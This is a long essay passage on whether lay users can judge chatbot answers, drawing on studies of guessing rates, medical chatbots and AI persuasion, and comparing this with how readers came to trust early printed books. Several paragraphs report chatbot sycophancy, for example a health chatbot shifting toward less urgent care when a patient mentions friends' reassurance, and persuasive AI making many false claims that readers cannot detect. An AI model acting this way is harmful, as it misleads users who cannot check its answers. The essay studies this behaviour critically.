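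Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 hard questions correctly and never give a partly right answer. (The 60 is invented, and the real models don't all get the same number right.) With a guessing rate of 59%, the first model gives a wrong answer to about 24 of the remaining 40, so 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. With a rate of 4%, the second gives fewer than two wrong answers, or under 3% of its total. An expert might spot many of the first model's errors, but a lay user would be much safer with the second model, which gets no more questions right but declines to answer nearly all the others.

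However, a model can have a low guessing rate and still know little. In one of the firm's earlier rankings, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The rates are also a poor guide to how often a chatbot with a search engine will be wrong about train times, because the test questions are hard and the models can't look anything up.

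A model can also go wrong through sycophancy, the tendency to lean towards what the user seems to want. Lay users are more likely than experts to start with a mistaken idea, so a chatbot that goes along with its users' ideas will do lay users more harm. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical chatbots, cites research showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

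Hua and colleagues describe a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in which some messages mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. In borderline cases, this raised the odds of a changed recommendation almost twelvefold (plausible range about 4 to 37), usually towards less urgent care. A friend's opinion is weak medical evidence, so an effect of that size is hard to defend. In Hua and colleagues' own experiment, however, models without special instructions objected in 8 of 9 runs when a patient announced a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep despite the symptoms, so models seem to resist an openly dangerous plan better than a reassuring remark.

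### What the user accepts

In the Oxford trial, the chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users then wrote down, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this ability more directly. They showed 301 Americans a series of questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The score was the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so someone who couldn't tell them apart would score 50%. With the AI's ordinary explanations, participants scored about 59–60%. The models' own internal probabilities, which users don't see, scored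 75–78%. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the AI's. They chose the same answer as the AI 82% of the time, although the AI was right only about half the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the AI was right in 39%. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now outdated, but the finding is mostly about the readers, who have presumably changed less than the models.

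When Steyvers and colleagues matched the AI's wording to its internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with "I am not sure", people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers didn't improve. Lay users can learn from a warning that an answer may be wrong and still not have a better one.

Asking the chatbot how sure it is doesn't solve the problem either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify which text a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't predict whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

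Domain knowledge should help people catch an AI's mistakes, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which experts were better at disregarding hallucinations. In the paper's own experiment, people took a timed exam about a software product with an AI assistant available. On questions where they used the assistant, novices averaged 49% and experts 68%. However, the analysis included only 13 people, and the experts may have scored higher because they already knew more of the answers.

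In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five doctors rated the same chatbot answers to patients' questions. The lay people rated every model favourably and barely distinguished between them. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the doctors thought them more accurate and complete. This sample is also small, but the results suggest that a company that tunes its chatbot to lay users' ratings could be selecting for the wrong qualities.

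Users gain more from language models when they know the field. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without. The Oxford participants gained nothing from using chatbots. The two trials used different cases, so the comparison is loose, and it can't show whether the students were better at describing the case or at judging the reply. Trained users can still rely on wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both effects, and the trained consultants who chose the wrong brand on GPT-4's advice also relied on it when they shouldn't have.

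Mistakes are hardest to catch when they agree with what the user already thinks. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, chose a diagnosis and then heard a recommendation from what they took to be an AI. The researchers had scripted the recommendation to agree or disagree with the participant's choice. People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the recommendation disagreed with it. When it agreed, they almost never did, and they became more confident.

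People who drop their own view nearly half the time seem to be deferring to the AI, not showing confirmation bias as the paper suggests. Their deference would be useful if the AI reliably contradicted mistaken users, but it is dangerous with a sycophantic AI, which repeats a user's wrong idea as expert opinion and leaves the user more certain of it.

### Can people judge a machine that argues better than they do?

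Unlike the three models in the Oxford trial, those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) were trying to persuade people. Four experiments with 6,923 people compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned bonuses for doing well. They shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

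The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared.

False claims left people feeling that they had learned a lot, just as true ones did. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation). Knowing more about the topic gave only a little protection. The AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones.

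After five to ten months, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about politics, but less so about medicines, because someone may take one the same evening, before the influence fades.

These systems had instructions to persuade, and the topics were mostly matters of opinion, so the results don't show that an ordinary health chatbot manipulates its users. But an ordinary chatbot also produces long, fast replies full of specific claims, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises users' confidence. Reading an answer carefully to judge whether it seems convincing is therefore a weak safeguard, because bad answers can seem convincing too, and a more capable model will probably make both good and bad answers more convincing.

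A fixed rule, such as always asking a pharmacist about medicines or checking train times on the railway's own website, is more reliable because it applies however good the AI's answer sounds. Such rules depend on someone else having the right answer and on the user knowing when to consult them. Where neither condition is met, Hackenburg and colleagues seem right to conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on the people who build and deploy the AI.

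### Would better models solve the problem?

There is a good argument that more accurate chatbots would make safe use independent of expertise, even if users never improve. Suppose experts catch 60% of a chatbot's wrong answers and lay users catch only 10%. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, experts miss a wrong answer in 8% of cases and lay users in 18%. If it is wrong 1% of the time, those rates fall to 0.4% and 0.9%. Lay users are still more than twice as likely to miss an error, but both rates are low and the gap is only half a percentage point. For many tasks, that would meet both conditions for expertise-independent use.

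The argument is strongest for mistakes the AI makes when it has all the facts. The Oxford models chose the wrong action 44% of the time on their own, so better models could have helped a lot.

The calculation assumes that the catch rates stay constant. They may well fall as models improve, because the remaining mistakes will tend to be subtle and people have less reason to check a source that is nearly always right. But even if lay users caught no mistakes, a chatbot that was wrong 1% of the time would mislead them only 1% of the time. The argument therefore mostly holds for acceptance, provided the error rate on the user's actual questions is that low.

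Reducing wrong answers also means losing correct ones, however. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least certain answers until the error rate falls to 5%. If the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as is typical in published studies, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers, and it answers only about 38 of every 100 questions. A developer who wants a helpful product may prefer to let it guess. This may be why guessing rates differ so much between models of similar ability, and why a more capable model doesn't necessarily guess less. The rates can fall quickly when a developer makes reducing them a priority. The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, well above those of the two Gemini 4 models, although the test has since been revised.

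A model can't reason about missing facts, such as a water tablet the user hasn't mentioned, but it can ask, and a better model should know what to ask. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) are optimistic about this in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They were responding to Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT Health sent 51.6% of emergencies to care that wasn't urgent enough. That test had forced the chatbot to choose from four options and prevented it from asking questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five 2026 models 17 scenarios, both in exam style and as patient-style messages, and blamed the exam format for the failures. According to Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, OpenAI similarly said that it designed the product for follow-up questions, not single answers.

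They are probably right that an exam in which a chatbot can't ask questions is a poor test of it. But no patients took part in their experiment either, and in the Oxford trial free conversation with real people made results worse. Hua and colleagues' models were also free to ask questions in July 2026, and most gave advice first. The models asked good questions about chest pain, so they plainly had the medical knowledge, but they didn't usually ask when nothing sounded wrong. More medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily change that.

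Lay users don't necessarily get the best models. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in diagnosis, included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna because they were the free versions people were most likely to use for self-diagnosis. Anthropic and OpenAI were already selling stronger models. Repeating the Oxford trial with the newer free models could show how much they have helped. The original trial paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

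## How did readers come to rely on print without knowing how it was made?

People who can't judge a chatbot's answer from its wording need some other reason to trust it. Buyers of early printed books had a similar problem. Johannes Gutenberg finished printing his Bible in Mainz around 1455, and for generations ordinary readers had little way of knowing whether a printed text was accurate, or even who was responsible for it. By 1500 most new books had a title on the front, because titles helped printers sell them, but systematic checking of the contents took centuries to develop. People who treated themselves using printed medical advice waited longest for protection.

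### What could go wrong with an early printed book

Adrian Johns, a historian at the University of Chicago, reports in *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books* (1998) that by about 1525 unauthorised printers were already producing versions of Martin Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his own printers. Some of these copies may have been good, but a buyer couldn't tell, and nobody who answered to Luther had checked them. Even authorised printers took liberties with a text because, Johns explains, they saw themselves as craftsmen who interpreted it for readers. An author who wanted control over the wording had to go to the printing house and watch.

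The publisher's name might be false too. From 1660, many banned or pirated books bore the name of Pierre Marteau, an invented publisher in Cologne. The real printers, often Dutch, used the name to hide from the authorities.

Misprints were another problem for readers. In 1631 the King of England's Bible printer left the word "not" out of the seventh commandment, which became "Thou shalt commit adultery." He had to pay a heavy fine for the edition, which became known as the Wicked Bible. Readers could easily catch this mistake because they knew the commandment by heart, but a wrong dose in a medical recipe would have looked to them like any other number.

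An accurately printed book could also do great harm. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, published the *Malleus maleficarum* ("hammer of evil-doers"), the first printed handbook for witch hunters. It described witchcraft as a satanic conspiracy and gave magistrates methods for trying suspects, including torture and the use of hearsay. Most books of the time had only one edition, but this one had 28 by 1650. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

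Researchers who compared 553 Central European cities found that a city was more likely to hold its first witch trial when printers had recently reissued the *Malleus*. When the number of editions from the previous ten years was 2.8 rather than the average of 1.1, the odds were about 30% higher. The researchers expected a stronger effect in cities closer to the printing towns, but distance made no difference. This weakens the finding, because the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that rose and fell over the same decades could produce the same pattern. Trials in nearby cities also made a first trial more likely, so the book was probably one cause among several. Still, there is direct evidence that officials used it. Nuremberg's city council was consulting it by 1489, and the authorities in Trier used it to justify trials in the 1580s.

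The *Malleus* looked highly respectable. The first edition contained an endorsement from Cologne's theologians, a papal bull and an imperial decree against witches. Its supposed co-author, Jacob Sprenger, was a professor at Cologne, though he probably wrote none of it. A cautious magistrate who checked the book's backing would have been reassured.

### The outside of the book

Most of the features that now let readers judge a book in a few seconds began as solutions to printers' own problems. The title page is the best-documented example. A medieval manuscript usually opened with an incipit, a short line meaning "here begins", and went straight into the text. Margaret Smith, in *En blank side og dens mulige anvendelse* ("A blank page and its possible use"), explains that this was enough because scribes mostly worked to order and knew the buyer, and the few people who owned books had so few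 that they knew them thoroughly.

A printer, by contrast, made 100 or 300 copies for strangers and had to store them until they sold. The copies were unbound stacks of folded sheets, and the top page got dirty. Smith, a historian of typography, argues that printers began leaving the first leaf blank to protect the text. As they stocked more titles, they printed a short label on the blank leaf to tell the stacks apart. They then noticed that attractive labels helped sell books, and added woodcuts and borders.

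Her counts fit this account well. Of the 313 editions in her sample from 1470–74, only 2 open with a title, while 148 open with a blank page. Of the 630 from 1485–89, 201 open with a title and 254 with a blank page. By the last years of the century, about three quarters open with a title and blank first pages are rare. If the two had served separate purposes, printers would presumably have kept both, with the blank page protecting the title. No evidence survives of exactly how printers stored their stock, so that part of the argument is inferred from what would have been sensible. *The Creation of the Title Page in French Incunabula* finds similar timing in France, where printers took up the title page during the 1480s and used it habitually by 1500. With a title page, buyers could identify a book without having to read or recognise its opening lines.

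The printer's name and the place of printing took longer to appear at the front of books. In 1457 Gutenberg's former backer Johann Fust and his partner Peter Schoeffer put their names and the date in a closing note, called a colophon, at the end of a psalter. Few rules required this, and many printers left such details out. According to Whiki's *Smith 2000*, a set of notes on Smith's book about the title page, over 40% of editions at the end of the fifteenth century had no date or printer's name. The details moved to the title page during the sixteenth century, when a growing trade was sending unbound books to separate booksellers, as Gonville & Caius College's *Title pages* describes.

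Printers with a good reputation wanted buyers to see their names, and a reader who knew nothing about a text could then rely on the printer's reputation. This also gave other printers a reason to pass off their books as the work of a reputable printer. The Venetian printer Aldus Manutius was famous for his compact editions of the classics, which printers in Lyon copied. In 1503 he published a list of the copies' misprints so that buyers could recognise the fakes, but the Lyon printers used the list to correct their next copies.

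A statement that an edition was new or corrected could save readers from comparing two versions line by line, but it was also an advertisement. Newberry Library's *Printer's Errors* describes how the printers and editors of Antonio Mancinelli, an Italian schoolmaster, boasted, even after his death, of his diligence in correcting their texts. By the seventeenth century, English title pages commonly announced a second or third edition, but some booksellers just put a new title page on old, unsold sheets, so the statement was useful only if the buyer trusted the person who made it.

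Indexes are older than printing, and printers soon realized that they would help sell books. A work by Saint Augustine on preaching, printed in the 1460s, has an index of 230 entries for just 29 pages of text. The entries refer to paragraphs marked with letters, and the preface explains how to use the index. Schoeffer later mentioned it in an advertisement. Printed leaf numbers followed in 1470, in a sermon by Werner Rolevinck published in Cologne. This booklet also had one of the first title pages, but its printer didn't use either feature regularly, and numbering became common only during the sixteenth century.

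Page numbers are far more useful in print than in manuscripts. Two scribes copying the same work would usually break the pages in different places, so an index to one copy was no good for the other. A printer could pay someone to make one index for a whole edition. Correctors, the educated staff who prepared texts for the press, did much of this work. According to *The Culture of Correction in Renaissance Europe* in the London Review of Books, they wrote contents tables, indexes, chapter headings and even introductions. Readers could then find a fact without reading the whole book or knowing how the author had arranged the subject.

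### Asking readers to correct the book

Lists of errata, or printing errors, appeared by the 1470s. One in a 1478 Venetian edition of the Roman poet Juvenal filled two pages. In England the lists often came with an apology. Adam Smyth, in *Queer Failure and Early Modern Books* (2025), counts about 471 English books from before 1640 with notices about their own errors written in continuous prose, ranging from 11 words to 1,921. Many more have a plain list.

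William Lambarde's history of Kent, printed in 1576 while the author was away, includes a notice listing more than a hundred corrections. The notice sorts the faults by severity, from those that only spoil the look of the page, to those that break the rules of spelling, to those that twist the author's meaning, to those that overturn it completely. Readers are asked to enter the important corrections "with thine owne pen" before they start, with the reminder that correcting one copy is much less work than correcting six hundred.

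Errata lists gave readers a chore that required no knowledge of the subject. Someone who knew the subject had already found the mistake and worked out the right wording, and the reader only had to copy it in. Authors had a motive to supply the lists because mistakes made them look ignorant, and printers did too because a list was far cheaper than reprinting.

Errata lists also show that copies of the same book could differ. Printers often stopped the press to fix a mistake but used the sheets they had already printed, because paper was expensive. According to a 1586 list shown in Early Printed Books' *errata list*, most of the faults were corrected during printing, but many leaves still had them. Readers therefore had to check their own copy for each mistake before correcting it. Publishers were still pasting correction slips into books in the twentieth century, according to Gonville & Caius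 College.

### Guilds, licences and copyright

A dishonest printer could fake any of these features, so their value depended on whether anyone would punish the fraud. In England, printers themselves first did much of this policing. In 1557 the Crown chartered the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, bookbinders and booksellers. Members entered the titles they owned in a register, and other members were not supposed to print them. The Company's officers could search printing houses and seize illegal books.

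The Crown wanted to stop heresy and sedition, while the stationers wanted to stop competitors, and nobody was mainly concerned with accuracy. Johns notes that for about the first 250 years printers supported government regulation because it kept the trade stable enough to invest in. The system also happened to help readers, because a registered book had an owner whom others could find and complain about.

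The Crown had required official approval of books since the 1530s. The Licensing Act of 1662 renewed the system and required printers to put their names on what they printed. When Parliament let licensing lapse in 1695, England became, by Johns's account, the first country to do without it, and the trade protested loudly. The Statute of Anne, the first copyright act, did not fill the gap until 1710. It gave the owner of a new book the sole right to print it for 14 years, with another 14 if the author was still alive, and gave the owners of existing books 21 years.

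The Statute did not require books to be true or free of misprints. It probably helped readers indirectly, because a publisher with years of exclusive sales ahead had more to lose from a bad reputation than a pirate who would soon move on to another title. That incentive works best for faults that readers can discover after buying a book. They soon notice missing pages, but may never learn that a remedy the book recommends is useless.

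Libel law, which developed alongside these rules, protects the people a book describes, not the people who use it. A printer could face ruin for printing a false story about a bishop, but usually lost nothing by printing false advice about fevers.

Subject experts began checking texts much later, and mostly for scholarly journals. Henry Oldenburg, who founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in London in 1665, chose the contents largely himself. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, gave the job to a committee in 1752 and began asking for written reports from referees in 1832. The journal *Nature* made outside review a general requirement only in 1973.

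| Year | Step | Years since Gutenberg's Bible |
|---|---|---|
| 1557 | The Stationers' Company receives its charter | about 100 |
| 1662 | The Licensing Act requires approval and the printer's name | about 205 |
| 1695 | Licensing lapses | about 240 |
| 1710 | The Statute of Anne takes effect | about 255 |
| 1752 | A Royal Society committee starts selecting papers | about 295 |
| 1832 | The Royal Society begins using written referees' reports | about 375 |
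| 1973 | *Nature* requires outside review | about 520 |

The dates alone don't prove that institutions are slow, since scientific papers couldn't be peer reviewed before there were scientific journals. Even so, title pages came much sooner than referees' reports, and commercial motive explains much of the gap. Adding a title page helped a printer sell more books that year, whereas a publisher who paid an expert to check a medical manual bore the cost while most of the benefit went to readers, who couldn't tell a checked manual from an unchecked one. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) lists editors, peer review and libel law among the institutions that tempered the effects of print. It stresses that these took sustained effort by people inside and outside the trade, and needed continual revision.

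### Did the press itself make texts reliable?

Historians disagree about how much of print's reliability came from the press itself. The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued for the press's importance in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes introduced new errors each time they copied a text, so copies of copies differed more and more. Printing gave scholars in different cities the same text, so they could compare notes, report mistakes to the author and build on a better edition. Eisenstein called this property fixity and wrote, in a passage quoted by A Working Library, that "typographical fixity is a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning."

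Johns attacked this view in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that a press can fix a text only if people use it in particular ways, and that early printed books gave readers about as many problems as manuscripts had. One of his examples was Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623, whose spelling and page numbering are erratic. No two copies were alike, according to The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book*. Another example was the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whom Eisenstein had used to illustrate what printing did for science. Johns pointed out that Tycho got reliable books by controlling every step, from writing to distribution. Galileo, who couldn't do that, had to put up with piracy and corrupted texts like everyone else.

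Eisenstein and Johns debated the matter in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004) summarises the exchange. Eisenstein thought they agreed more than reviewers had suggested, but accused Johns of skipping hundreds of years. She said he had made the original revolution disappear by running together the first print shops and the steam-driven industry of four centuries later. Johns replied that he too regarded the arrival of print culture as one of the most important episodes in Western history, and that he meant to supplement her book, not replace it. He objected that she treated the qualities of print as given, when historians ought to explain where they came from.

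Other scholars have taken both sides. Worden, in *Pens and Heads*, admired Johns's book but thought Eisenstein had argued her point less insistently than Johns's criticisms implied. Stallybrass goes further, arguing that the case for a printing revolution is even stronger than Eisenstein made it. On the other side, the Cambridge librarian David McKitterick catalogued the many ways early printing introduced variation. In a review of McKitterick's *Print, Manuscript and the Search for Order, 1450–1830*, Johns (2006) took this as proof that standard texts were a cultural achievement and the press only one contributor to it.

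Eisenstein and Johns disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Eisenstein compares printed books with manuscripts, and the evidence supports her on this. Lambarde's hundred corrections made sense only because hundreds of readers had copies with much the same mistakes. A scribe could not have issued such a list for six hundred manuscripts, since each would have had different errors. Johns compares early printed books with the dependable ones people later took for granted, and he is right that the press alone didn't produce those.

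For a lay reader, Johns's point matters more. Identical copies spread a mistake as faithfully as the truth, as they did with the missing "not" in the 1631 Bible. This fixity made errors worth finding, because one discovery could help every owner of the book. But somebody still had to look for the error and have a reason to publish what they found.

### Tables that sailors couldn't recompute

Sailors relied on printed navigation tables that few of them could have calculated. To find a ship's latitude, a navigator measured the height of the sun above the horizon at noon, then looked up the sun's declination (its angular distance north or south of the equator), which changes every day. Any error in the table caused an equal error in the latitude, and each minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) put the ship's calculated position off by one nautical mile.

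John Hamilton Moore's *New Practical Navigator*, a popular British manual, wrongly treated 1800 as a leap year, although a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. From 1 March, its table of the sun's declination was therefore a day ahead. For that date it gave 7°11′ south instead of 7°33′, so a navigator who followed it correctly would place the ship 22 nautical miles too far north. That error could be fatal at night off a rocky coast. Nothing in the table would have aroused suspicion, since 7°11′ is an ordinary declination for the time of year.

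Nathaniel Bowditch, a self-taught mathematician from Salem, Massachusetts, recomputed Moore's navigation tables for an American publisher and found about 8,000 errors. Most must have been too small to matter, since the book was popular. In 1802 he published his own manual, *The New American Practical Navigator*, which the US government still publishes in revised form. Sailors who bought it didn't need to know how he had done the calculations, or that Moore's tables had contained errors.

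Astronomers began trying to control such errors as soon as they could print tables. *Printing and Misprinting*, edited by Della Rocca de Candal, Grafton and Sachet (2023), has a chapter on error control in the first printed book of astronomical tables, which the German astronomer Regiomontanus published in 1474. Three centuries later Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made checking routine for the *Nautical Almanac*, whose first edition covered 1767. Two people, known as computers, worked out the same figures separately at home, and a third, the comparer, looked for differences.

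The method depends on the two computers making their mistakes independently. If each gets one figure in a hundred wrong, both will be wrong about the same figure only once in 10,000, and even then the comparer will notice unless they have made the same mistake. But if one copies from the other, the comparer will find no disagreement, and one figure in a hundred will still be wrong. Around 1770 Maskelyne dismissed two computers whom the comparer had caught copying.

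Further errors crept in at the printer's, where workers set every digit by hand. Checkers could find many of these without repeating the original calculation, by subtracting each entry from the next. In a table of a smoothly changing quantity, the differences change smoothly too, and a misprint stands out. Here is a table of squares in which the square of 13 should be 169, but the printer has set 189:

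| Number | Printed square | Increase from the line above | Change in that increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | | |
| 11 | 121 | 21 | |
| 12 | 144 | 23 | 2 |
| 13 | 189 | 45 | 22 |
| 14 | 196 | 7 | −38 |
| 15 | 225 | 29 | 22 |
| 16 | 256 | 31 | 2 |

Every number in the last column should be 2, but three are off by +20, −40 and +20, the pattern produced by a single entry that is 20 too high. The checker can therefore locate the mistake and correct it. The method is less good at finding an error of one unit in the last decimal place, which can disappear among ordinary rounding errors. It also misses most of a mistake like Moore's. He had the right numbers against the wrong dates, so his declinations would still have changed smoothly from day to day.

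In the 1790s the mathematician Georg Vega offered a gold ducat for each error that readers found in his tables of logarithms, which navigators and astronomers used to simplify long multiplications. Publishing corrections was a separate problem, because they could be wrong themselves and would not reach a captain already at sea. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 listed nineteen errors in Michael Taylor's tables of logarithms, but one of the nineteen corrections was wrong. A later almanac made another mistake in trying to fix it, and a third had to print an "Erratum of the Erratum of the Errata of Taylor's Logarithms".

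Compilers also copied from one another, so a mistake could survive for a long time. In the 1820s Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, examined some Chinese logarithm tables in the Royal Society's library. He found six errors that Adriaan Vlacq had published in Holland in 1628. The shared errors were evidence of copying, so agreement between the two books didn't show that their figures were correct.

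Even a correct table could pick up errors when a printer reset the type for a new edition. The Paris printer Firmin Didot avoided this in the 1790s by making solid printing plates for a set of logarithm tables. When someone reported a mistake, he could correct it without disturbing the rest, so each printing was at least as accurate as the last. This is close to the fixity that Eisenstein described, and it arrived more than three hundred years after Gutenberg. It required a new technique, a printer willing to pay for it and readers who reported mistakes.

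Tables were also an unusually favourable case. Each entry had one right answer, experts could compute it, and governments with navies were willing to pay them to do so. Medicine had none of these advantages for most of the history of print.

### Home doctors and miracle cures

Checking by experts protects readers only from mistakes that the experts can recognise. William Buchan's *Domestic Medicine*, first published in Edinburgh in 1769, told families how to treat themselves and sold about 80,000 copies in his lifetime. Much of its advice about fresh air, cleanliness and diet was sensible, but it also recommended taking a large quantity of blood at the start of pleurisy, an inflammation around the lungs. The title page correctly identified Buchan as a physician, but readers couldn't learn from it that this treatment was harmful. Other doctors were unlikely to correct the advice, since most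 would have agreed with it.

The makers of patent medicines, which were mostly unpatented remedies with secret ingredients, exploited readers more deliberately, and some in the book trade willingly helped them. John Newbery, the London publisher famous for his children's books, also sold Dr James's Fever Powder, which contained the toxic metal antimony. In *The History of Little Goody Two-Shoes*, which he published in 1765, the heroine's father dies of a fever in a place where nobody can get Dr James's Powder. Newbery's reputation among parents as a publisher of safe books helped to sell them a dangerous drug.

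In the nineteenth century newspapers came to depend on this advertising. Mrs Winslow's Soothing Syrup, which American mothers gave to teething babies, contained morphine. Beecham's Pills, a British laxative, were advertised as worth a guinea a box. The British Medical Association had the pills analysed for its book *Secret Remedies* (1909) and found that the ingredients of a box cost about half a farthing, roughly one two-thousandth of a guinea. Many newspapers refused to carry advertisements for the book.

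American law restricted false claims about medicines in small steps. From 1906, makers had to state on the label whether a medicine contained morphine, alcohol or certain other drugs, and could not make false statements there. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that this ban covered lies about the ingredients but not lies about what the medicine could cure. Congress banned false cure claims on labels the following year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud. Congress did not give a federal agency clear power over false advertisements for medicines until 1938.

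Books remained mostly outside such laws. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two Californians had used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both fell critically ill and needed liver transplants. The American publisher had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The readers cited earlier cases in which courts had treated faulty aeronautical charts as defective products and held their makers liable. The judges rejected the comparison, reasoning that a chart is like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use one.

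## How much did readers of print have to be taught?

Title pages, indexes and errata lists were useful only to people who could read. Readers never needed to know how a printer set type, but reading takes most children years to learn, and some governments required that it be taught. Sweden made everyone learn to read, and Massachusetts fined parents who didn't teach their children and later made its towns appoint teachers. By contrast, England for a few years threatened most of its people with prison for reading the Bible.

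### Sweden examines everyone

Swedish priests kept track of their parishioners well before any national law required it. In 1622 the bishop of Västerås ordered his clergy to keep a book listing everyone in the parish, according to Nilsdotter Jeub (2019), in *Kyrkböcker* ("Parish registers"). The Church Law of 1686 set rules for the whole kingdom and required priests to make sure that boys and girls learned to read, so that they could "see with their own eyes what God bids and commands", as translated in *Sweden*, a handbook on the country (Guinchard, 1914).

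In Sweden, families did most of the teaching. As late as 1768, the country had about 165 permanent schools for more than 2,000 parishes. Lindmark (2022) explains in *The church examination registers and the development of literacy* that the head of each household was responsible for teaching the children and servants, though mothers and elderly relatives usually taught the children. A child started with an ABC book, then memorized Martin Luther's Small Catechism, and finally studied a longer explanation of it.

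Each year the priest went from village to village and examined people in their homes. He entered the results in a register, often with a column for each text. In the northern diocese of Härnösand, many priests later used a symbol shaped like a bridge. The bridge showed how well someone read, its central leg showed how well they understood, and the dots above it showed which texts they knew by heart.

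Adults had to keep passing these examinations for the rest of their lives. Anyone who knew too little could be refused Holy Communion or permission to marry. Johansson (1985), in *Popular literacy in Scandinavia about 1600-1900*, adds that priests could test people who moved away.

Egil Johansson, a clergyman who became a professor of education, used the registers to work out when Swedes had learned to read. Many early registers are missing, so he compared people of different ages in later ones. For example, if most 20-year-olds in a register from 1740 could read and few 70-year-olds could, reading probably spread among children sometime between about 1680 and 1730. The method assumes that people learned young, which fits a campaign aimed at children. Anyone who learned late would make reading seem to have spread earlier than it did.

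He found that reading was already spreading in the seventeenth century and rose quickly after 1700. By the early nineteenth century a large majority of Swedes could read, and most of those who couldn't were old. Women started behind men but caught up during the eighteenth century. All this happened before an 1842 law required every parish to set up a school. Guinchard's handbook had called the progress under the 1686 law "in many cases small", but nobody had yet counted the registers systematically. Lindmark, who worked with Johansson for several years, writes that later research has changed only details.

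Even so, the figures may somewhat overstate how well people could read. Priests treated the early registers as private papers, and people often threw them out when a priest died. Priests who kept careful records may also have been careful teachers, so the surviving registers may come from better-taught parishes. Johansson also counted any sign of reading ability, however basic.

### Reading, reciting and judging

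The usual ABC book contained the Lord's Prayer, the Creed and the Ten Commandments, which most children had already heard many times. A child who said them aloud might have been reading or reciting, and a priest examining a whole village could easily have missed the difference. Memorising soon became the main skill. From about 1750 critics complained that it was often mechanical, with little understanding. The official explanation of the catechism published in 1810 advised teachers to wait until a child could read securely before having the child memorise, but the old habit lasted into the twentieth century.

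Some historians therefore distinguish restricted literacy, the ability to read familiar religious texts, from advanced literacy, the ability to read anything. In their view, most Swedes in 1800 had only the first kind, and the second spread with the schools of the nineteenth century. Lindmark cites a study of ordinary people's autobiographies that found exceptions, people who had become much better readers in the eighteenth century because they needed or wanted to.

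Priests also graded comprehension, but only of the catechism as the Church explained it. Criticising that explanation was unlikely to raise a parishioner's mark. From 1726 to 1858 Swedish law also banned religious meetings outside the state church, except for family prayers, so neighbours who had learned to read the Bible could not lawfully meet on their own to discuss it.

Knowing how to read is roughly like knowing how to operate a chatbot, since people need it to use print at all. Sweden taught nearly everyone to read without teaching them much about how to judge what they read.

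### Massachusetts turns from parents to towns

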